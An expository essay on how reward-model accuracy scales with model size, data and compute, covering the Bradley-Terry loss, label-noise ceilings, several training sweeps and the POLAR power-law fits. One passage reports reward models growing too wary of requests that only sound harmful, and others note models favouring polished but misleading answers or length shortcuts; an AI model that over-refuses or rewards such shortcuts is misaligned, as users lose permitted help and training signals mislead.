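# Power-law scaling of reward model accuracy, and how far to trust near-perfect fits to a few training runs

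## What reward models are and what a scaling law claims

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses, and supplies the training signal for another model. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn raw language models into chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. Because the policy learns from these scores rather than directly from human judgements, errors in the scores can become errors in the policy.

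Anyone who trains a reward model has to choose its size. For ordinary language models, a well-known guide is the power law that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, a smooth curve along which prediction error falls as models, data and compute grow. Several groups have since looked for the same curve in reward models, and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one with correlation coefficients approaching 0.99. The meaning of such a claim depends on which of a reward model's two kinds of error is plotted.

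### From preference pairs to a loss

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses, each with a label that marks the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and released about 65,000 of their choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models that offered two replies at every turn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes instead of hired labellers in *WorldPM*. They took pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred.

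The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and puts the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and this becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a raw reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

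To get a score out of a language model, developers usually add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training then adjusts the network to lower the Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair in which the label prefers response $c$ and rejects response $r$, with scores $s_c$ and $s_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_c - s_r) = \ln\left(1+e^{\,s_r - s_c}\right),$$

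averaged over all pairs. Stiennon and colleagues write the left-hand version, Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the right-hand one, and the two are identical. A model that gives both responses the same score incurs a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, which is chance level. There is nothing exotic in this: as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, reward model training is logistic regression on reward differences.

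Preference accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of pairs not used in training on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the label prefers. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy always depends on whose labels are used. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the summarization work, the smallest reward model (one billion parameters) matched the dataset's labels on about 63% of pairs but agreed with GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, only about 40% of the time.

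### What a fall in loss buys

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, whereas the loss also depends on the size of the gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists the loss on a single pair as about 0.05 when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, 0.31 when it scores slightly higher, 1.31 when it scores slightly lower, and 3.05 when it scores much lower. Suppose one reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly by small gaps and the other 10% wrongly by large gaps. Its average loss is 0.59. A second model that ranks only 80% correctly, but by large gaps, and the other 20% wrongly by small gaps has an average loss of 0.30, about half that of the more accurate model.

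That example cheats a little, because neither model is calibrated. A calibrated model is one whose stated probabilities come true, so that of all the pairs on which it gives 80% to one response, the label agrees on 80%. For the simplest calibrated case, suppose that the model has the same confidence $p$ on every pair. Its accuracy is then $p$, and its loss is

$$L = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Put in $p = 0.85$ and the loss comes out at 0.423. A loss of 0.373 corresponds to $p$ of about 0.877. A 12% fall in loss has therefore bought 2.7 points of accuracy. The exchange rate depends heavily on the starting point:

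| Loss before | Accuracy before | Loss after a fall of about 12% | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 50% | 0.610 | 70% | 20 |
| 0.423 | 85% | 0.373 | 87.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.199 | 95% | 0.175 | 95.8% | 0.8 |

Real models are more confident about some pairs than others, and for a calibrated model this makes the formula overstate accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model is certain, and right, on half the pairs and assigns 50% to each option on the other half. Its accuracy is 75% and its loss is 0.347, but the formula converts that loss to an accuracy of 89%. Because the entropy function above is concave, the formula gives the highest accuracy a calibrated model can have at a given loss. The table's conversions are therefore optimistic, not estimates for any particular model.

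Reward models can be close to calibrated on data like their training data. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap on such data and compared it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Bai and colleagues also warn of significant robustness failures once a policy reaches much higher scores.

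How well a loss predicts performance also depends on the data used to measure it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for ordinary language models, average benchmark accuracy followed a single curve against validation loss, whatever the training settings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a weaker relationship. Ranking language models by loss on held-out training documents had an agreement score of just 42% with ranking them by benchmark results. The score rose to between 87% and 94% when the developers measured loss on data they had selected for the purpose. A smooth curve in the loss on held-out training documents would therefore have been a poor guide to benchmark performance. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent the same problem in reward models.

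### The ceiling on accuracy

Unlike a loss, which can keep halving, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a formula like "accuracy grows as a power of scale" must fail at some point. With human labels, it fails well before accuracy reaches 100%.

Suppose that each label matches the true preference with probability $q$, independently of everything else. A perfect reward model then agrees with the labels a fraction $q$ of the time. Nobody observes $q$ directly, but two labellers who judge the same pair agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Stiennon and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Solving for $q$ gives 0.83, so the ceiling on measured accuracy would be 83%. This is higher than the 72% agreement rate because a second labeller also makes mistakes, while a perfect reward model makes none.

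This assumes that noise falls evenly on all pairs, and it probably doesn't. At the opposite extreme, if labellers guess at random on 56% of pairs and never err on the rest, they still agree 72% of the time, but the ceiling is also 72%. Something in between is more plausible. For example, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who are right with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and β sets the labellers' skill, so they often misjudge near-ties but rarely misjudge obvious cases. In the appendix of Stiennon and colleagues, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. If noise were even, the majority vote would agree about 78% of the time, whereas if all errors came from random guessing on some pairs, it would do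 no better than a single labeller. That puts the ceiling nearer to 83% than to 72%, although the comparison rests on the subset of pairs that had enough shared labels.

Other datasets have other ceilings. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60% to 75%, which under even noise would mean ceilings of roughly 72% to 85%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and their crowdworkers. (That last figure mixes two groups of people with perhaps different tastes, so the formula does not apply to it.)

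A reward model can also score above such a ceiling if labellers share a habit, such as favouring long answers, because their errors are then no longer random and the model can learn them. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of speech labelling, calculates that its test labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a score much above this would mean agreement with labeller error. The same reasoning applies to preference labels.

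Noise in the training labels is a milder problem than noise in the test labels, which affects the measured accuracy however large the model grows. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Only fully random labels brought it close to chance, at 53.2%. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Random flips pull the probability that the model learns towards 50%, but not past it as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, so they mostly lower the model's confidence without changing its ranking.

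Label noise also limits how low the average loss can go. If labellers agree 72% of the time, the minimum is about 0.45 when every comparison is equally noisy, and about 0.39 when labellers choose at random on some comparisons and always agree on the rest.

### Three candidate curves

Let $X$ stand for scale, which may mean parameters, training data or compute. Three formulas for the effect of scale come up again and again:

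$$L = \beta X^{-\alpha} \qquad\quad L = L_\infty + \beta X^{-\alpha} \qquad\quad A = a + b\log X$$

The left formula is a pure power law in loss. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls with scale. With α = 0.05, ten times the scale cuts the loss by 11%, and lowering it from 0.423 to 0.373 takes about twelve times the scale. The middle formula adds a floor $L_\infty$, the loss that remains at any scale. In the right formula, accuracy $A$ rises by a constant number of points with every doubling of scale. Stiennon and colleagues describe their results this way, with about 1.8 points per doubling of model size, and Bai and colleagues also describe roughly log-linear trends.

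When human labels are noisy, only the middle formula can hold indefinitely. A pure power law eventually falls below the floor set by label noise, and a straight line in accuracy eventually rises above the corresponding ceiling. The straight line does so sooner than one might guess. A reward model at 70% accuracy that gains 1.8 points per doubling in size reaches 83% after a 150-fold increase.

Within the range of a typical experiment, though, the curves are hard to tell apart. If a pure power law with α = 0.05 starts at a loss of 0.50, and the calibrated formula converts loss to accuracy, then accuracy rises from 80.0% to 83.6% to 86.4% over two tenfold increases in scale. A straight line between the end points would pass through 83.2% in the middle, a difference of 0.4 points. The sampling error of one accuracy figure on 2,000 test pairs is about 0.8 points. Other formulas besides these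 three are possible too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared several specifications on preferences from a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a square-root-logarithmic form fit well.

When $X$ is compute, it usually means $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token, about two for the forward pass through the network and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a reward model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens thus takes around $4\times10^{19}$ operations. Reward models nearly always start from a language model already trained with far more compute, which $6ND$ for the reward training alone doesn't include. Exponents for different axes are also not directly comparable. If data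 grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of $N$, so an exponent of 0.10 against parameters is the same trend as 0.05 against compute.

The pure power law is appealing partly because it is easy to recognize on a plot. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log\beta - \alpha\log X$, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The correlation coefficient $r$ measures how close points lie to a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the points that the fit explains. For a straight-line fit it equals $r$ squared, so an $r$ of 0.99 is an $R^2$ of 0.98. Neither number depends on how steep the line is, so a loss that barely changes over a thousandfold increase in compute can have an $r$ as close to −1 as a loss that falls sharply.

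There are two questions about reward models. The first is whether preference accuracy, and not just some loss, grows predictably with scale. The second is what a near-perfect fit to a few training runs adds, given that most people in the field already expect bigger models to do better.

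## Training sweeps on human and forum preferences

The most direct way to test whether preference accuracy grows predictably with scale is a sweep, in which researchers train reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs and evaluate them on the same held-out pairs. Early sweeps used hired labellers' choices. Later ones used forum votes, which are far more plentiful, and the most recent used unlabelled web text.

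### Hired labellers

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 summary comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 points per doubling of model size and about 1.1 points per doubling of training data, so doubling the model improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. Over the full range of the experiment, these trends add up to about 11 points for model size and a little over 3 for data. Both slopes are approximate and were given without uncertainty intervals.

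Each model in this sweep is the best of several. The order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer affected results, so Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and kept the model that did best on part of the validation set. This is a sensible way to get a good reward model, but it can slightly distort the slope of accuracy against model size, because it gives a small advantage to any size that got more seeds. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.7 standard deviations above the best of three.

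News articles offer a better check, since the reward models had trained only on Reddit posts. On pairs of news summaries, the model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the one with 6.7 billion 66.5%, which works out at 1.7 points per doubling. (Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.) So the trend survived a change of subject matter. It fared worse on ten artificial tests, each of which pits a text against another that the researchers meant to be worse. The larger model did better on six of these and worse on four. Five of them show the spread:

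| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model correct | 6.7B model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Original summary | The same, with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
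| Title of the post | The title, repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

At 1.8 points per doubling, the larger model should be about 4 points ahead, but it is 40 points ahead on one test and 26 behind on another. There is only one model of each size here, so the random seed may account for part of this, but behaviour clearly doesn't change as smoothly with size as the average on ordinary pairs suggests.

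The models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* cover a much wider range, with seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the last. Askell and colleagues tested whether training on comparisons scales better than imitating the good responses, and found that it depends on the data. Preference models did far better than models trained by imitation where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, and they often improved faster with size. The two methods did about equally well where an answer is either right or wrong, as with code that must pass tests. The pattern held on at least three datasets of each kind.

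Askell and colleagues also tried an extra stage of training, on pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history, before the models saw any of the final data. With only 500 final pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and had no visible effect on smaller ones, which made the curve against model size steeper. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less from it. The slope therefore depends partly on what the models learned beforehand and how many labels they get.

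Flaws in human judging can also flatten a curve. In the same work, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of language models and picked the better replies. The models' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the judging, which hurried workers did with only simple instructions.

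Bai and colleagues kept the seven model sizes and the forum training stage, then trained on a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, with 5% held back for testing. Accuracy was roughly log-linear in both data and model size, but they again reported no interval. For the data trend, they read accuracy off the training curve, which is reasonable when each pair appears only once and the learning rate stays fixed. The trends were more regular when they modelled helpfulness or harmlessness alone than when they mixed the two.

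Their one exception was the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, where Bai and colleagues found more complex patterns that "defy simple trends". This is surprising because the figure of 1.8 points per doubling comes from the same data. Differences between the two sweeps might explain it. The smallest model of Bai and colleagues is twelve times smaller than the smallest in the original experiment, their largest is four times larger than the original largest, and all seven of their models had been through the forum stage. But if a simple trend were a property of the preference data, both groups should have found it.

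Accuracy also depends on how hard the test pairs are. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. On a separate test that researchers wrote by hand, the 52-billion-parameter model made three very confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

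Extra data does not help uniformly either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. Training on a larger share of the pairs improved accuracy on held-out pairs by different amounts for different datasets, and it sometimes lowered the score on RewardBench.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Labels from paid annotators are expensive, so those datasets are small. Wang and colleagues avoided this expense by using forum votes. Before the sweep, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange gave the best results on all five benchmarks they tried. On RewardBench, for instance, it reached 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from its mathematics board alone did nearly as well as the whole site, at 83.3%. Pairs with wide vote margins had no consistent advantage over pairs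 with narrow ones.

Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs, or about 30 billion tokens, and trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model saw each pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. Each curve therefore follows a single training run, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. Each model size has its own curve, and three sizes are too few to establish a law relating loss to model size.

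The tests fall into three groups. Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that looks good but contains a planted error, strays off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge or instruction following. Subjective tests check whether the model matches the preferences of users who voted on Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two chatbots' replies), trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, or GPT-4.

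| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6) | No improvement on any | Falls weakly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (3) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The adversarial results are the most encouraging, because training a policy will expose exactly such weaknesses. It seems that more preference data can correct the errors that the large model of Bai and colleagues made on polished falsehoods.

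Wang and colleagues call the objective results an emergent phenomenon because they appear only in larger models. A simpler reading is that picking the right answer to a graduate-level physics question requires knowing some physics, and forum votes can only draw out knowledge that a model already has. Even for the largest model, a falling loss doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the 72-billion-parameter model still picked the correct answer in only 60% to 64% of pairs after further training on ordinary preference data.

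Wang and colleagues give no exponents or confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how well these curves support the term "power law". They describe the training loss as falling logarithmically and the loss on the adversarial tests as falling by a power law, but these two shapes look much alike over a modest range.

The comparison between sizes is also weakened by the use of one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all three models. Wang and colleagues had chosen it through trials on the 7-billion-parameter model. Stiennon and colleagues tuned each size separately and ended up with a rate three times as high for their 1.3-billion-parameter model as for their 6.7-billion one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 10 × 10⁻⁶, but the smallest model may have been more sensitive to the learning rate, which could explain some of its failure on the objective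 tests.

One of the programming tests shows how easily a test set can distort a curve. Results on it were erratic, so Wang and colleagues examined its answers, which came from four language models. Among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, the shorter ones were mostly correct, with a correlation of about −0.6 between length and correctness. A reward model could therefore have scored well on them by favoring short answers, even if it couldn't judge code. Wang and colleagues removed Haiku's answers, which seems right.

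In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report safety tests that show a pattern not seen in the table. On the harmlessness part of a benchmark called RMB, loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Results on another benchmark may explain this, because the models got better at handling truly harmful requests and then levelled off, but late in training became too wary of requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

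### A drop that no smooth curve predicts

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. At the same time, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each training update, spiked and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and believe the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

They may be right, but this is one event in one run. The model never trained on the same pair twice, so memorizing pairs cannot explain the drop. Without a second run that uses the pairs in a different order, it's hard to say whether the drop came from the model or from that stretch of data.

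For extrapolation, the cause matters less than the timing. Going from 12.6 to 15 million pairs is only a quarter of a doubling on a logarithmic axis, yet a smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs and extended that far would have predicted too high a loss. Extrapolations in scaling research usually cover factors of ten or more.

### Does style explain the flat curves?

The subjective tests are the closest of the three groups to what reward models are for, so their flat curves need an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that style is the cause. People and AI judges both tend to favour long answers with many headings, lists and bold type. If a reward model loses this preference as it trains, it will disagree with these judges more often about style, which may cancel out any accuracy it gains from learning about substance.

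They demonstrate part of this directly. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the correlation between the model's choices and answer length shrank with more data and larger models, although it stayed above the correlation between human votes and length. When the preferred answer was the longer one, the model's accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed at about that level. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose steadily with the logarithm of the training data. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from pairs on which length is a misleading clue, so the steepness of the measured scaling trend depends on the share of such pairs in the test set.

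To find out whether style also explains the subjective tests, Wang and colleagues adjusted for it statistically. For each test pair they took the gap $D$ between the two scores and a list $Z$ of style differences (length, lists, headers and bold type), and combined them into

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z.$$

They then chose α and β so that σ(R) fitted the test labels as closely as possible. Because β accounts for style, the remaining loss depends on what the reward model has learned beyond style. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with β set to zero.

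This calculation also rules out general overconfidence as the whole explanation. A model that grows more confident with training can have a rising loss on noisy labels even while its ranking improves. But α rescales all score gaps to fit the labels, which corrects for general overconfidence. The curves still don't slope downwards after this adjustment, as they would if overconfidence were the whole problem.

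The results only partly support the style explanation. On the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels, controlling for style changed the loss substantially, and the change grew with training and model size, as expected if the model's scores come to depend less on style. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind. Style therefore seems to have hidden a benefit of model size.

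Adjusting for style does not explain why more training data failed to help. None of the curves improved with training even after the adjustment, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. The HelpSteer2 labels are the hardest case for their account. Trained annotators produced them under strict quality control, and controlling for style barely changed the loss, yet the loss still did not fall with more training data. Length and Markdown therefore don't explain why that curve is flat. Other differences in taste between forum users and annotators might explain it, and Wang and colleagues mention emotional and cultural ones, but they did not measure them.

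An experiment with two AI judges gives the style account better support. Wang and colleagues had a small language model write 256 answers to each question and used successive versions of the reward model to pick the best. The picks became shorter as training went on. In one benchmark, Arena Hard, the judge is instructed to value conciseness, and the picks' scores kept rising until about 10 million training pairs. In the other, AlpacaEval, the judge is instructed only to choose the best output from a human perspective, and the 72-billion-parameter model's picks scored highest after 0.6 million pairs, 4% of the way through training.

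The model had still learned something useful for subjective judgements, even where the curves were flat. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 comparisons, its style-controlled accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was 66.7% with the forum stage first and 64.8% without it. With 800,000 comparisons from another source, the gap shrank to 0.8 points (68.9% against 68.1%). Askell and colleagues had also found, with much smaller datasets, that forum data helped most when other labels were scarce. Apparently, the forum stage teaches the model distinctions that matter to Chatbot Arena users, and a few thousand labels then teach it which side of those distinctions the users prefer.

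### Web text without any votes

Forum votes still come from people. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did without them. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treated the opening as a prompt. The true continuation counts as the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch count as rejected ones. The reward model trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps scores near zero. Eleven million tokens, less than a thousandth of the forum data, were enough for a measurable effect. They started from four models in two families, and list these scores on RewardBench and its harder successor:

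| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Within each family, the larger model does better, but two sizes per family are too few to fit a curve. Fitting a single line through all four models would be a mistake, because switching from Llama to Qwen at 3 billion parameters raises the score by 4.4 points on one benchmark and 10.0 on the other, which is in the same range as the gains from size. Unlike the Llama models, the Qwen models had also already been trained to follow instructions.

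Choices about the training procedure mattered as much. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Fan and colleagues report the gain on RewardBench 2 over the same model before this training. It was 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence and 0.8 when they cut only between sentences, probably because the wrong continuations were then too easy to spot. A batch of 32 passages gave 7.7 points and a batch of 8 gave 1.0. Tripling the size of the Llama model, by comparison, added 3.0. (The gains from these choices are the highest that each run reached at any point, so they flatter all the settings somewhat.)

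The effect of batch size also makes it unclear what the data axis should measure. Training compares each passage with every other continuation in its batch, so a batch of 8 yields 56 comparisons and a batch of 32 yields 992. For the same 11 million tokens, the larger batch supplies more than four times as many comparisons. A curve plotted against tokens would have a different slope from one plotted against comparisons, and neither is obviously the right one.

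Although the training text was all mathematical, the best configuration gained 5.4 points on safety questions and 7.4 on the other non-mathematical ones, as well as 16.1 on mathematics. This fits with the strong results from StackExchange's mathematics board. Training improves something in these reward models that isn't specific to the subject of the training data, which makes it even stranger that scores on Wang and colleagues' subjective tests stayed flat.

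### One pair of models, many slopes

Differences between the sweeps could come from the models, the training data, the settings or the tests. The further training by Wang and colleagues makes it possible to hold everything except the tests fixed. They trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models on three standard preference datasets without the forum stage, and listed the style-controlled accuracy of each on the same benchmarks. Subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's gives the points gained from a tenfold increase in size:

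| Test | Trained on 7,000 pairs | Trained on 100,000 pairs | Trained on 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Flawed but polished answers (OffsetBias) | +4.3 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| MATH problems, PPE benchmark | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| MATH problems, RM-Bench benchmark | +2.1 | +1.6 | +11.3 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

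A tenfold increase is about 3.4 doublings, so the gain on Chatbot Arena votes is 0.4 to 0.6 points per doubling, a third or less of what Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. The two mathematics rows are for benchmarks that draw on the same collection of problems but pair different answers. With 800,000 training pairs, the benefit of the larger model is 0.4 points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other.

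Label noise accounts for some of the spread. Suppose again that each test label is independently right with probability $q$. A reward model that agrees with true preferences on a share $A$ of pairs then has a measured accuracy of

$$qA + (1-q)(1-A) = (1-q) + (2q-1)A,$$

so noise multiplies every slope by $2q-1$. With $q = 0.83$, the estimate for the summary labels under even noise, the factor is 0.66, and a true gain of 2.7 points per doubling would appear as 1.8. With $q = 0.7$ it would appear as 1.1. Votes by anonymous visitors to a website are probably noisier than the choices of trained labellers, and part of the gentle slope on Chatbot Arena may be no more than that.

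Noise of this kind can flatten a trend but not reverse it, as long as labels are right more often than wrong. Something else must explain the negative figures for harmlessness and the largest model's rising loss on that benchmark during the forum training. Most likely, the test rewards something that larger models do less often, such as answering a question that only sounds dangerous.

The sweeps agree most closely on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, which are the least demanding test. Stiennon and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all found that larger models do better on these pairs, although Bai and colleagues' results on summaries were irregular. On pairs from other sources, the same increase in size can improve performance greatly, leave it unchanged or reduce it. None of these main trends comes with a confidence interval. Dou and colleagues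 fitted a much closer curve to five models, but even with small residuals, it describes only the pairs on which they measured the loss.

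## The POLAR study: five models and an R² near 0.99

Dou and colleagues call their method POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning. A POLAR reward model spends most of its training learning to tell whether two responses came from the same language model, without any preference data. It then trains on a small set of human rankings. The near-perfect fits describe the first stage, so what they imply for preference accuracy depends on how much of what the model learns there carries over to the second.

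### Recognizing the source of a text

Each training example begins with a passage of ordinary text, cut off after 1 to 1,024 tokens. Two language models, drawn at random from a large pool, continue it. The first writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second writes one, $B_1$. The reward model then reads the opening together with $A_1$, which serves as a reference, and scores each of the other two. It should give the higher score to $A_2$, which has the same source as the reference:

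$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B_1)\big)$$

This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with "same source as the reference" replacing "preferred by a labeller". Labelling takes no computing beyond what is needed to generate the text, and the labels are never wrong because the researchers know which model wrote each text. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens this way, about 120 times as many as in Wang and colleagues' forum data.

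Their argument for the task starts from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for straying from the initial policy. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,\tau)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, τ is a response and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

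$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The remaining term measures how much more likely the response is under the ideal policy than under the initial one. A good classifier would use the same measure to tell the two policies apart, so a reward model can be seen as a policy discriminator. The algebra is sound and explains the form of the task, but it concerns an ideal policy, and neither of the two policies in POLAR's first stage is ideal. Experiments are needed to show whether learning to recognize which policy wrote a response makes a model a good judge of quality.

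Although the labels are exact, no model could solve the task perfectly, because two language models sometimes write the same thing. Of the 131 base models (models without chat training) in the pool, 78 are checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of a single model, InternLM3-8B. If every base model is equally likely to be drawn, about 35% of the pairs of base models consist of two such checkpoints, and those saved close together should be very hard to tell apart. The loss therefore has a floor here too, so a pure power law can't hold forever.

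### Adding human rankings

The second stage uses 150,000 examples, each with a prompt and three responses that human annotators ranked. The best response becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Dou and colleagues describe a method in which all three responses come from the same policy, so the model can't use a response's source to predict its rank. According to their appendix, however, many prompts came from existing datasets with two responses each, and a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 supplied the third. On some examples, training may therefore still reward the model for recognizing a response's source.

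The finished model needs a reference answer whenever it scores anything. Dou and colleagues show what this does with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", using a one-sentence reference. The code repository InternLM's *POLAR* repeats the test with a longer reference that spells out the word. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these scores to nearly identical sets of responses:

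| Response | Score with short reference | Score with long reference |
|---|---|---|
| States that there are 3 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 2 | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 2 | −10.94 | −8.47 |
| States that there are 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |

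The two fully correct responses take the top two places in both columns, but their order depends on which one looks more like the reference. The score thus mixes correctness with resemblance, and a closer resemblance doesn't guarantee a higher score. When the task was to sum up the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence, a near-copy of the reference with the facts changed scored −7.71, slightly below a different but accurate joke at −6.92.

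### What the two laws describe

For the scaling experiment, Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They then fitted the loss on held-out data against the number of parameters $N$ and against training compute $C$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

The first fit uses the five model sizes. For the second, Dou and colleagues tracked each model's loss throughout training and fitted the best loss for a given amount of compute. Both exponents are small:

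| | Against parameters | Against compute |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.9886 | 0.9912 |
| Fall in loss per doubling | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Fall in loss per tenfold increase | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Increase needed to halve the loss | about 12 million times | about 630 million times |

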